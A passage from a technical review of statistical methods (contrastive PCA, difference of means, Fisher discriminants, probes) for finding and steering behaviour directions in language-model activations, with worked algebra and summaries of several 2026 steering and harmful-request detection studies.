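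Shuffling the labels shows what the procedure produces when the datasets do not differ. The researcher centres each dataset, pools them, randomly reassigns prompts to foreground and background, and repeats every step of the analysis, including the choice of γ and the number of dimensions. Without centring first, a difference between the means would add variance to both shuffled sets. If 12 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Prompts made from one template should be reassigned as a group, because treating near-copies as independent makes chance results look rarer than they are. A small p-value shows that the datasets differ, but the cause could be a confound such as prompt length.

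Splitting each dataset in half and running the method on both halves tests whether the result is stable. The principal angles between the two resulting subspaces measure how well they agree. They should agree better than in shuffled data, since a dominant axis can appear in both halves whatever the labels. Another test is how well a subspace predicts a variable of interest. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1*, a study of the visual cortex, trained a model to predict a variable from neural activity, then compared its accuracy on new activity reduced to one subspace with its accuracy on activity reduced to random subspaces. These tests can't rule out a confound that recurs in both halves, such as ancestry, which Gorla and colleagues warned about.

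Finally, a researcher should vary γ and report every result. On the mouse proteins, Carilli and colleagues ran the standard contrastive PCA software with its default settings, and it returned four values of γ (0, 28.94, 492.39 and 623.55). Publishing only the clearest of the four plots would hide how much the finding depends on γ. The researcher should also vary the background. *Feature Selection in the Contrastive Analysis Setting* (2023), which develops a neural network method for selecting individual measurements, varied the number of background samples. It also included a control in which the network that summarises the background kept its random starting values. If a result still appears when the background summary is random, the background probably contributed little to it.

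### Assumptions that activations may break

Park and colleagues tested BasCoD on single-cell data, and Hawke and colleagues tested their method on images, sensor readings, and gene and protein measurements. The following points about activations are therefore inferences from how language models work.

Both tests assume that a few directions explain most of the structure and that the rest is noise. Activations probably don't divide so cleanly, because a model represents many concepts at once and some of them vary only slightly. Any choice of d_x and d_y would then be partly arbitrary and could exclude a behaviour with low variance.

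The guarantee for the principal-angle method also requires that extreme values be rare and that the variances of the main components be well separated. Both conditions are doubtful for activations, because a few entries can be enormous and a single axis can dominate a layer. Independence is another likely problem, since researchers often generate hundreds of prompts from a few templates, and the effective sample may be much smaller than the number of prompts.

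Strict uniqueness may be too demanding as well. A model may represent some degree of refusal or suspicion even on ordinary requests. The direction would then vary in both datasets, and the contrastive dimension would be zero. Like contrastive PCA, the principal-angle method centres each dataset on its own mean, so it would miss a uniform shift between them.

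## When do contrastive methods, difference of means and probes give different answers?

Contrastive PCA uses each dataset's variation around its own mean, the difference of means uses only the two means, and a trained probe uses both. Depending on the prompts, the three methods can give nearly the same direction or completely different ones, and we can predict which with a little algebra.

### A shift that every foreground example shares

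Suppose the background activations have covariance Σ, and the foreground activations are the same except that the behaviour adds a fixed vector δ to every one of them. Subtracting each dataset's own mean removes δ. The two covariance matrices are then equal, and contrastive PCA works with

C_X − γC_Y = Σ − γΣ = (1 − γ)Σ

The matrix no longer contains the vector δ. When γ is below 1, the top eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance, as in ordinary PCA. When γ is above 1, it is the direction of least variance. At γ = 1 the matrix is zero and all directions tie, so on real data sampling error alone would determine the top eigenvector. The variance-ratio method has the same problem, because every ratio equals 1.

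The difference of means recovers δ without difficulty here. Experiments on language models can easily come close to this case, for instance if a model refuses every harmful prompt in the foreground and answers every harmless one in the background. Abid and colleagues write that contrastive PCA is not designed to discriminate between the two datasets, and that the directions specific to the foreground need not be the best ones for telling the datasets apart.

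### A foreground that only partly shows the behaviour

Now suppose that only a fraction p of the foreground examples show the behaviour. The foreground mean moves by pδ, so examples with the behaviour lie on one side of it and examples without lie on the other. This spread survives centring:

C_X = Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At γ = 1, subtracting the background leaves p(1 − p)δδᵀ, whose top eigenvector points along δ. The method therefore finds the behaviour's direction without labels for which foreground examples show it. If every foreground example shows the behaviour, but to varying degrees, the variance of its strength replaces p(1 − p).

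In genomics, contrastive methods had their main successes with a mixed foreground and a uniform background. The shocked mice included animals with and without Down syndrome, and the leukaemia cells came from before and after a transplant. Abid and colleagues include this design among their recommended comparisons. For refusal, the equivalent would be a foreground of borderline requests that the model refuses about half the time and a background of requests that it always answers. *Skin-Deep* (2026) compares an aligned model (the foreground) with the base model it was trained from (the background). If alignment training added refusal only on harmful prompts, a set of harmful and harmless prompts would give a mixed foreground.

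Contrastive methods work best when half the foreground examples show the behaviour. That was the case in the earlier worked example, where the variance ratio was 5. If only a tenth showed it, the ratio would be 2.44. With 400 prompts in each dataset and 50 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts an estimated ratio of about 3.4 for that direction, not far above the 2.9 that chance alone produces. If one in twenty examples showed the behaviour, or nineteen in twenty, the direction would be indistinguishable from noise.

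The formula also assumes that the behaviour is unrelated to everything else that varies in the foreground. Suppose topic has variance 100 in both datasets, but the prompts that trigger the behaviour average 2 higher on the topic axis than the other foreground prompts. At γ = 1, the contrastive direction is then 22.5 degrees from the behaviour axis, only slightly better than the 26.6 degrees from labelling the foreground prompts and taking a difference of means. Raising γ to 1.1 subtracts more of the background variance, which is large along the topic axis, and reduces the angle to 8 degrees.

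### Differences in spread alone

The difference of means fails when a behaviour makes activations spread further in both directions along some axis without moving their centre, because the two means coincide. A linear probe also fails, because no single threshold separates a wide cloud from a narrow one with the same centre. Contrastive PCA finds the axis, but the projection onto it doesn't detect the behaviour by itself. If both clouds are normally distributed along the axis, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the projection has an AUROC of 0.5, while its distance from the centre has an AUROC of 0.70.

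Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, propose a way to detect differences in variance using the difference of means. They multiply each activation by a random matrix with more rows than columns, then apply a function whose slope changes at zero to each resulting number. The function's average output depends on how spread out its inputs are, so a difference in variance becomes a difference in means. Their proof guarantees a gain only when the overall difference in variance is large compared with the difference in means.

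### Two ways to keep the shared shift

When every foreground example shows the behaviour, a researcher can centre both datasets on the background's mean instead of centring each on its own. The foreground's scatter around that mean is Σ + δδᵀ, and the background's is still Σ. Their difference at γ = 1 is δδᵀ, so the top eigenvector again points along δ.

When groups are measured from a common centre, the position of that centre affects how much of the difference between their means remains after subtraction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) introduces contrastive covariance steering, which compares one target group with several others and measures them all from the average of the group means. With only two groups, that average is halfway between their means. Each group's scatter then gains δδᵀ/4, where δ is the difference between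 the means, so subtracting one from the other at equal weight again cancels the shift. With ten groups, if the nine comparison groups share the same mean, 80% of δδᵀ remains.

Using a common centre brings back every difference between the means, including those unrelated to the behaviour. If the foreground prompts are also longer, δ is the shift due to the behaviour plus the shift due to length, and the scatter matrix contains only their sum, not the separate shifts. When the covariances are otherwise equal, contrastive PCA with γ = 1 and a common centre gives the same direction as the difference of means, but with more computation.

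The other repair uses pairs, such as the same request with a desirable and an undesirable reply. *EasySteer* (2025), the steering library by Xu and colleagues, offers two versions. The first subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members and runs PCA on the results. These vectors come in opposite pairs, so their mean is already zero and the shared shift remains when standard PCA subtracts the mean. The second runs PCA directly on the differences within pairs. The mean of these differences is δ, so subtracting it can remove the shared shift unless the researcher turns centring off. An eigenvector can point either way along its axis, so the library projects the positives and negatives onto it and flips it if the positives score lower.

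In *HeadEdit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the shared shift is lost through centring. They paired replies that call an external tool with replies that don't, centred the differences, and kept the top eight components. These components retained 43.0% of the squared length of the mean difference in Llama 3.2 3B, 62.1% in Qwen3 4B and 79.6% in Gemma 3 4B. Eight random directions would retain about 0.3%. The figures are probably so high because the shift varies in strength from prompt to prompt, so the differences also vary along its direction.

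He and colleagues centre the differences to reduce the influence of response format, tone and generic wording. For Llama's tool calls, they add the mean difference back as one of the eight directions, which slightly improved control. They suggest that Llama switches into tool-calling along one shared direction, while the remaining variation tracks which tool it calls and with what arguments.

Pairing cancels whatever the two members of a pair have in common, such as the topic of the request, but not something that differs in the same way in every pair. If every undesirable reply is also shorter, the direction that uncentred PCA finds in the paired differences will include length. The difference of means will include it too, since it is exactly the average of the paired differences over the same examples.

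### Fisher's discriminant and trained probes

Fisher's discriminant, which the Berlin researchers used to classify EEG trials, has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹δ

When the axes vary independently, Fisher's direction divides the gap between the means on each axis by the variance on that axis. If the variance is the same in every direction, the division changes only the length of the vector, and Fisher's direction is the difference of means. Pham and colleagues point out that the two remain close when the variances are similar. If the largest variance is κ times the smallest, the cosine between the two directions can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.8 for κ = 4 and about 0.2 for κ = 100. The two directions can therefore differ greatly for activations in which a single axis holds most of the variance.

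A trained probe often falls somewhere between them. For bell-shaped groups with equal covariance, the ideal weights of a logistic probe point along Σ⁻¹δ. In practice, researchers usually penalise large weights, which for the closely related ridge regression gives

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. As λ grows, Σ matters less and w turns towards δ. Two researchers with the same data and different penalties can therefore report different "probe directions".

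The variance-ratio method belongs to the same family. With the background's mean as the common centre, the ratio for a direction v is

vᵀ(Σ + δδᵀ)v / vᵀΣv = 1 + (v·δ)² / vᵀΣv

and the direction that maximises it is Σ⁻¹δ. When every foreground example shows the behaviour, then, repairing the ratio method produces Fisher's discriminant, and repairing contrastive PCA at γ = 1 produces the difference of means. Neither repair gives a researcher anything new in that case.

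### Filters and patterns

A vector can serve as weights for reading a property from activations, or it can describe how activations change when the property changes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls the first a filter and the second a pattern. Neuroscientists had often treated a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain carries a signal, and the paper shows that this can be badly wrong.

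In one of their examples, two groups differ by 3 on channel 1 and not at all on channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. Fisher's filter is proportional to (1, 2), so it gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of channel 1 to cancel noise, as the probe did in the earlier two-number example. The filter's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the group label, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone.

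To convert a filter into its pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply it by the covariance matrix. In the example this gives (1, 0), which correctly identifies channel 1. For Fisher's discriminant the calculation is very short:

Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ

The pattern of Fisher's filter is the difference of means. All the work that the covariance did in cleaning up the score cancels out.

Haufe and colleagues also ran 100 simulations with 64 channels, in which a strong distractor overlapped with a weak signal. The filter from an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the signal's true pattern, and penalties raised this to 0.65 or 0.76. Converting the filters to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the group label did equally well, and for two groups that covariance is proportional to the difference of means. The brain-imaging study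 *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses the same conversion because decoders can give weight to locations with no relevant signal.

The distractor in those simulations was unrelated to the label. Haufe and colleagues warn that a large artefact with even a slight correlation with the label can dominate the pattern. Prompts that differ a little in topic create this problem.

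### The worked example with different means

The earlier example had three independent axes: topic, format and behaviour. Their variances were 110, 25 and 5 in the foreground and 100, 25 and 1 in the background. Suppose the foreground mean is also 3 higher on topic, because the prompts weren't perfectly matched, and 2 higher on behaviour, because half the foreground prompts shift by 4. Fisher's filter uses the average of the two covariances, which has variances of 105, 25 and 3. The last column below gives the AUROC for separating foreground prompts that trigger the behaviour from those that don't, assuming normally distributed noise.

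| Vector | Topic | Format | Behaviour | Cosine with behaviour | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Fisher's filter | 0.03 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Pattern of Fisher's filter | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Difference of means after contrastive projection | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.998 |

The topic gap is small compared with the natural spread of topics (standard deviation about 10), but it is larger than the behaviour gap, so the difference of means points mostly along topic and barely detects the behaviour. Fisher's filter divides the topic gap by 105 and the behaviour gap by 3, which almost eliminates topic.

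The difference of means is just as contaminated when it is used for steering. A push large enough to add 4 along the behaviour axis also adds 6 along topic. The pattern of Fisher's filter is the same vector, so it has the same fault. Steering with the filter itself would work well in this example, but only because the axes are independent. In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, it would change the uninformative channel twice as much as the informative one. This may partly explain why probes steered so much worse than the difference of means in AxBench. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) computes a logistic probe and the difference of means from the same activations, and uses the probe to measure detection.

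Converting a penalised probe into a pattern can worsen its alignment with the behaviour direction. With λ = 10, the filter still has a cosine of 0.99 with that direction, but its pattern has a cosine of only about 0.2, lower than that of the difference of means. The penalty shrinks the weights on low-variance axes most, and multiplying by the covariance then enlarges the components along high-variance axes.

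The last row of the table uses the idea behind contrastive covariance steering, which is to find a contrastive subspace and project the mean difference onto it. At γ = 1.1, with each dataset centred on its own mean, topic scores 110 − 110 = 0, format scores −2.5 and behaviour scores 3.9. The top direction is therefore the behaviour axis, and projecting the mean difference (3, 0, 2) onto it leaves (0, 0, 2). Xenos and colleagues tested this idea by skewing their training data towards one topic. The steering vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.85 without projection and 0.07 with it.

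The number of directions kept matters as much as γ. At γ = 1.1, topic ranks second, so a researcher who kept two directions would recover the same contaminated vector. At γ = 1.5, format ranks second, and keeping two directions does no harm because the means don't differ on format. Xenos and colleagues use 32 directions in their standard settings, which gives a confound more chances to be included.

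The result also depends on the centring. With the background's mean as the common centre, the topic gap adds 9 to the foreground's scatter on that axis, and the top direction at γ = 1.1 has a cosine of only 0.67 with behaviour. Raising γ to 1.5 brings the cosine back to 0.99. Separate centring is better here, but only because the foreground is mixed. If every foreground prompt showed a behaviour shift of 2, behaviour would have a variance of 1 in both datasets and a score of −0.1 at γ = 1.1, just below topic's score of 0, so the projection would keep the topic difference and remove the behaviour shift.

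### The case for the difference of means

Belrose (2023), in a post for the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives a theoretical argument for steering with the difference of means even though it picks up confounds. His premises are that researchers don't know how a model extracts a concept from its activations, and that their labels may be noisy or describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses.

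Suppose the model's version of the concept corresponds to some unknown linear score, β·h + α. Belrose assumes only that this score predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would. Then β·δ, the positives' average score minus the negatives' average score, must be positive, because otherwise some constant would predict the labels at least as well. Adding a positive multiple of δ to h therefore always raises the score.

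No other direction has this guarantee. In the worked example, suppose the model's score uses β = (1, 0, −1). This score passes Belrose's test, because β·δ = 3 − 2 = 1. But steering along the pure behaviour axis, u = (0, 0, 1), would lower the score, because β·u = −1.

That example also shows how much the guarantee's value depends on not knowing what the axes mean. The guarantee has to cover a model whose score rises with topic and falls with the behaviour, which nobody who understood the axes would take seriously. A score that depends only on topic also passes the test, and the difference of means raises it more than it raises a score that depends only on the behaviour. The theorem ensures that the push won't move the score the wrong way, but it doesn't limit side effects. A researcher who knows that topic differs only by accident has good reason to give up the guarantee and remove topic.

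A follow-up post from EleutherAI gives a similar result for erasing a concept. Suppose someone knows each example's label and wants to change the activations as little as possible, in squared distance, so that no linear classifier can predict the label. With two equally large groups, the best edit moves each group by half of δ towards the other, so that their means coincide. This removes the topic gap as well as the behaviour gap, since either would let a classifier predict the label. According to the post, the edit can make the concept easier for a nonlinear network to extract, because it depends on the label.

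### A confound that switches with the behaviour

Fisher's filter and the contrastive projection could remove topic because topic varied widely within both datasets. Suppose instead that all prompts that trigger the behaviour use one template and all other prompts use a different one. The behaviour adds a vector b and that first template adds a vector m, so the two vectors always occur together.

The difference of means is then b + m. Uncentred PCA on paired differences also gives b + m, as does contrastive PCA at γ = 1 when both groups are centred on the background's mean. If each group is centred on its own mean instead, contrastive PCA removes both vectors when the whole foreground shows the behaviour, and finds b + m when only part of it does. Fisher's filter may do worst, because a template that never changes within a group has almost no within-group variance, and dividing by that variance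 gives the template a very large weight. If the template axis has a gap of 1 between the group means and a variance of 0.01, its weight is 100, compared with 0.67 for behaviour.

A better formula would not separate the behaviour from the template when the two always occur together. The activations are the same whether the behaviour adds (0, 2) and the template adds (3, 0), or the behaviour adds (3, 2) and the template adds nothing. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings, where data analysis can't distinguish processes that naturally occur together from those the experimenter accidentally linked.

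Using a foreground that mixes prompts that trigger the behaviour with prompts that don't avoids the problem, as long as they all share the template. Centring the foreground and background separately then removes m, and contrastive PCA can still find b. This is the clearest advantage of contrastive PCA over a difference of means between foreground and background. But if the foreground prompts can be labelled, it is simpler to take the difference of means between those that trigger the behaviour and those that don't, which also cancels m.

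When the template varies with the behaviour, even a few prompts that break this link help separate their effects. If 5% of the prompts in each of two equal groups use the other group's template, the correlation between template and behaviour is 0.9. A regression on both labels can then estimate each effect, with standard errors about 2.3 times as large as in a balanced design with the same number of prompts.

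## How have covariance contrasts performed on language models?

At least five studies from 2026 built directions for language models from covariances or from closely matched backgrounds, and their results conflict. In one, projecting a difference of means onto a contrastive subspace improved steering in every setting tested. In another from the same month, Fisher and variance-ratio directions almost never steered better than the plain difference of means. One of the five included refusal among its main targets, and none tested deception or evaluation awareness.

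### Contrastive covariance steering

Contrastive covariance steering, which Xenos and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a contrastive subspace as a filter. It needs prompts for several concepts at once, for example dog training as the target and fishing, islands and dozens of other concepts for comparison.

1. Average each prompt's activations over all its tokens, at one layer.
2. Compute the mean μ_c for each concept c, then the average of these means, μ_G, which serves as the common centre.
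3. Compute each concept's displacement from the centre, δ_c = μ_c − μ_G, and its scatter around the centre, S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ, where Σ_c is the concept's own covariance.
4. For the target concept t, form A = S_t − γ × (the average scatter of the other concepts). (Xenos and colleagues write r for γ.)
5. Take the top k eigenvectors of A and project δ_t onto the space they span.

The steering vector is the projected displacement scaled to length one. While the model writes, the researcher scales this vector to a chosen fraction of the length of each token's activation, then adds it to that activation at the same layer. The best fraction was usually 0.5 or more, which is a very large change to the activation.

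The filter removes a confound when the other concepts' prompts vary enough along it. Suppose the target prompts lean towards cooking, so their mean lies 3 from the centre on the topic axis, with a variance of 10. Their scatter on that axis is 10 + 3² = 19. If the other concepts have an average scatter of 25 there, topic scores 19 − 25 = −6 at γ = 1. On the concept's own axis, the target might have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, for a scatter of 5, while the others have a scatter of about 1. That axis scores about 4, so the filter keeps it and drops topic. But if the other concepts' scatter on the topic axis were only 12, topic would score 7 and rank first.

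Xenos and colleagues tested this filtering by deliberately adding a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, sorted the prompts into five topic groups, and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. The projection made the skewed set's vector almost perpendicular to the topic direction (a cosine of 0.071 instead of 0.849). Training on the skewed set lowered the steering score by 46% without the projection (from 0.565 to 0.306) and by only 12% with it (to 0.543). Removing the topic direction by hand, using the topic labels, gave a score of 0.583.

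The projection therefore recovered most of the loss without topic labels. Topic is an easy confound to remove, though, because prompts for other concepts also vary in topic. The projection would not remove a template that appeared in every target prompt and nowhere else.

### Twelve wins, and the tuning behind them

The main experiment steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B toward four kinds of target: AxBench concepts, the Big Five personality traits, basic emotions, and truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With full tuning, contrastive covariance steering beat the six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and target type. The scores for Gemma are typical. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

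| Method (Gemma 2 9B) | AxBench | Personality | Emotion | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 79.5 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 71.9 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 84.8 |
| PCA on the target's activations | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Contrastive, k = 32 and γ = 1 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Contrastive, fully tuned | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 92.2 |

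The advantage was largest on AxBench, where the tuned method scored 75 to 151% higher than the difference of means. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better there. The margins were small on personality. For Llama, the tuned method scored 83.1 against 82.9 for Linear-AcT, a method that shifts and rescales activations at several layers.

For each concept, Xenos and colleagues chose k and γ by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, then picked the strength with the highest score, without cross-validation. They picked the strength for the difference of means the same way, but that method has no other setting to adjust, so the contrastive method had many more chances to fit the evaluation prompts. Fixing k at 32 and γ at 1 for every concept removes most of this advantage, and the contrastive method still won in 10 of the 12 combinations. It won in 11 with only k fixed, and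 all the losses in both cases were on personality.

The tuned values of γ ranged from 0 to 300. Across AxBench, personality and emotion, γ was 0 in 15 of the 186 combinations of target and model, meaning that no background was subtracted. In the rest, some subtraction did at least as well as none. With few prompts, values in the hundreds risk selecting directions that stand out only by chance. Xenos and colleagues warn that the scatter estimates become unreliable when there are few activations per concept.

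An ablation on AxBench separates the effects of two parts of the method, the projection and the use of displacement from the common centre instead of an ordinary difference of means. Adding the projection raised the score by 0.28 to 0.36 for the difference of means and by 0.17 to 0.19 for the displacement, which was already the better vector. Combining the displacement with the projection gave the best score in all three models. The ablation doesn't isolate the background's contribution, because part of the gain might come from projecting onto the target's own main directions.

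Most of the benefit came from the first five to ten comparison concepts. In a test on 20 target concepts, the average score was 0.811 with ten comparison concepts and 0.814 with 20, and it declined with 50.

Xenos and colleagues used a language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, to rate the outputs in every domain except TruthfulQA, and they checked its ratings against human ratings on AxBench. Twenty-three people rated 296 responses from five methods without knowing which method had produced each one, and their ratings ranked the methods in the same order as the model's. They preferred the contrastive method's response to each other method's on 58 to 67% of instructions, mostly because it expressed the concept more fully, though they rated it somewhat lower on fluency and relevance.

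The method's lead on personality also depended on the quality threshold. The standard rule counts only steering strengths at which fluency and relevance both average at least 85 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 90 cut the method's average gain over no steering from 29% to 17%, below Linear-AcT's 25%, although no Linear-AcT strength met the threshold for one of Gemma's five traits.

### Fisher and variance-ratio directions that rarely helped

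In the same month, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) reported a much less favourable result in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*. They tried to suppress each of seven traits, including sycophancy, hallucination, apathy and evil, in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Razdan and Balamurugan mainly studied the conceptor, a matrix computed from the covariance of activations that show a trait. Subtracting it from the identity matrix gives a filter that shrinks the directions in which those activations vary most. In practice, researchers also double every activation's distance from the trait's mean. Razdan and Balamurugan found that this doubling outweighed the shrinking, so even the direction that the filter shrank most ended up 1.66 times as long as before.

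They then repeated the steering with the matrix removed and everything else unchanged. Across 480 pairs of responses, the matrix changed many individual texts, but none of the 12 combinations of model and trait showed a clear difference in how strongly the responses expressed the trait. If they had compared the full procedure only with an unsteered model, they could have credited the covariance matrix with an effect that came from the mean and the doubling. This result shows why an ablation like that of Xenos and colleagues is necessary, but it isn't evidence about contrasts, because the conceptor uses no background.

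The contrasts appear in a smaller experiment in the same work. Razdan and Balamurugan started from the raw difference of means between responses to instructions that encourage a trait and responses to instructions that discourage it. They compared it with two alternatives, each scaled to the same length as the raw vector:

- a Fisher direction, with shrinkage applied to the within-group covariance
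- a variance-ratio direction, with the trait's covariance on top and the covariance of the other traits below, plus a constant of 0.01

The score for each was

S = (b − t) × a / 100

where b is how strongly the unsteered model expressed the trait, t is how strongly the steered model did, and a is the coherence of the steered text, all on scales from 0 to 100. The Fisher direction improved on the raw difference of means in 2 of 21 settings. The variance-ratio direction improved on it in 1 of 14.

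That single improvement is doubtful. It came from apathy in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the score rose from −20.04 to −17.70. A negative score means the steering strengthened the trait it was supposed to suppress. When b − t is negative, making the text less coherent brings S closer to zero, so a higher score may only reflect less coherent text.

The coherence ratings were also flawed, because the instructions told the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to ignore factual accuracy but required an absence of hallucinations for the top rating. Razdan and Balamurugan corrected this for their main experiment and had a second model re-rate the texts, but they did not rescore the Fisher and variance-ratio results. No person checked either judge's ratings.

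### Why the two studies might disagree

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Contrastive covariance steering | Fisher and variance-ratio tests |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Strengthen a concept or trait | Suppress a trait |
| Vector | Mean difference projected onto k directions | A single Fisher or variance-ratio direction |
| Centre for the covariances | Average of all the concept means | Each group's own mean |
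| Contrast | Subtraction | Division |
| Main judge | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Human check | 23 raters, on AxBench | None |

Xenos and colleagues tested some explanations for their method's success. Their ablation shows that the projection and the common centre each contribute, and their results with fixed settings show that tuning explains only part of the lead. Nobody has tested why the other study failed, so the following explanations are guesses of varying strength.

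Centring is the most convincing explanation for the variance-ratio result. Every foreground response came from a prompt telling the model to display the trait, so the trait probably shifted all of them in much the same way. Centring the foreground on its own mean removes that shift, while contrastive covariance steering keeps it by using a common centre.

This can't explain the Fisher result, because Fisher's direction starts from the difference of means. The likely problem there is that a direction can be good for detecting a property but poor for changing it. Estimation error may also contribute. The study collected only 100 activations per group, each with between 1,536 and 4,096 entries, and shrinkage makes a covariance estimated from so few samples usable but doesn't make it accurate.

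Suppression may also be harder to measure than promotion, because a model that seldom gives evil answers leaves little to suppress. But this floor also affects the raw difference of means, so by itself it should produce ties and small random differences, not make one method consistently worse. The published counts don't distinguish ties from losses.

A fourth possibility is that eigenvectors make poor steering vectors and that contrastive covariance steering succeeds because it starts from a mean difference. The tuning records are evidence against this as a general rule. When k = 1, projecting the mean difference onto the subspace and scaling the result to length one gives the top eigenvector, and the mean difference determines only its sign. Tuning chose k = 1 in 42 of the 186 combinations of target and model. In 40 of those, γ was above zero, so the best vector the search found was a single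 contrastive eigenvector.

Of the five studies, these cases also come closest to using contrastive PCA directly on activations. Unlike the original method of Abid and colleagues, they centre the foreground and background at a common point and average the background over many concepts. None of the five studies centres the foreground and background separately, subtracts the covariances and then steers with the resulting eigenvector.

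An experiment to settle the matter would need fairly few resources. Researchers could run contrastive covariance steering and the variance-ratio method on the same seven traits, in both directions, once with the common centre and once with separate centres, and have one judge score all the results.

### Subtracting a matched prompt

The choice of background may matter more than the formula. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (July 2026), Ye, Ran and colleagues kept the steering procedure fixed and varied the activations used to build the vector. They targeted four kinds of behavior: mentioning everyday things such as coffee or cats, adopting a style such as anger, refusing to answer, and giving nonsensical or false answers.

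Ye and colleagues first varied where they read the activations. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that requests the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, while vectors averaged over a finished answer that displays the behaviour succeeded 20% of the time. They conclude that activations contain more useful signal when the model is about to produce the behaviour than when the text already contains it.

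However, a state just before an answer also contains information about the question, the chat format and the words just written. To remove this, they introduced tail subtraction. For the target "dog", a full prompt contains an instruction to write about dogs, three worked examples, a new question and the start of an answer, such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The matched prompt contains only the tail, which is the same question and the same start of an answer. Ye and colleagues record the last token's activation for both and subtract:

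residual = activation with the full prompt − activation with the tail alone

Averaging the residuals over 16 prompts gives one steering vector, and taking their first principal component gives another. The cosine similarity between the full and tail-only activations was 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. This means that much of the full activation in Gemma and Qwen was unrelated to the target.

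The table shows the share of responses that expressed the target and stayed readable, averaged over the four families. The middle column uses prompts built the same way but with neutral, factual or helpful content in place of the target.

| Model and vector | No background | Contrasting prompts | Matched tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mean | 29% | 60% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B, PCA | 61% | 77% | 86% |
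| Llama 3.1 8B, mean | 17% | 35% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PCA | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mean | 41% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, PCA | 52% | 65% | 77% |

When Ye and colleagues used contrasting prompts, PCA on the paired differences beat the plain mean by 7 to 17 percentage points, even though they centred the differences first. PCA probably still worked because the strength of the shift varied from prompt to prompt, as it did in He and colleagues' tool-calling experiments.

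With the matched tail, PCA's lead shrank to between zero and 5 points. Switching from contrasting prompts to the matched tail raised the plain mean's success by 14 to 26 points. The average residual is also a difference of means, but with a better background. Choosing prompts more carefully could provide most of the gain that PCA had added.

The matched tail leaves some confounds. Full prompts are longer than the tails and include an instruction and examples. Any general effect of following an instruction would remain in the residual, whatever the target.

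The percentages are also optimistic because Ye and colleagues tried different layers to read, layers to change and strengths, then reported the best score for each vector. When they repeated some comparisons with settings chosen on separate questions, reading before the answer still did better, but those checks did not include tail subtraction.

Absolute success rates depended heavily on the judge. The standard judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, agreed with independent labels on 87% of 400 sampled outputs. When Gemma 3 27B rescored the comparisons between sources, Llama's success rate with vectors from finished answers rose from 12% to 59%. Finished answers were still the weakest source, so the ranking of sources is more trustworthy than the percentages.

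### Fisher directions for detecting harmful intent

Fisher's direction has worked better for detecting traits than for suppressing them, though its gain over a difference of means is small. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, used it to detect harmful requests. At every layer, they computed the Fisher direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and projected the last token's activation onto it, which gave each prompt one number per layer. They then used a very small classifier on features of this sequence's shape, including its final value, how steadily it rose and where it first became high.

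They measured success by F1, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, with a maximum of 100. For the harmful class, F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags.

| Direction at each layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Difference of means | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
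| Fisher, without shrinkage | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Fisher, with shrinkage | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The Fisher direction scored 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than the difference of means with shrinkage, but more than 15 points lower than a random direction without it. Omitting shrinkage lowered the score most with only 100 training prompts per class, from 79.6 to 52.1. This is the clearest measurement on language models of the problem that the theory predicts for poorly estimated covariances.

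Using some regularisation mattered more than which form it took. Mohammad and Bayazıt used Ledoit and Wolf's formula, which did best on the full data. With 100 prompts per class, adding a small fixed constant did better, scoring 81.7. Ignoring all correlations between entries, which leaves only 4,096 variances to estimate, scored 78.3 with 100 prompts per class and lost only about a point on the full data.

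Random directions also score high. A trained classifier that combines numbers from about 30 layers can detect many harmful prompts even when no single direction is a good one, so the choice between Fisher and the difference of means affects only the last few points.

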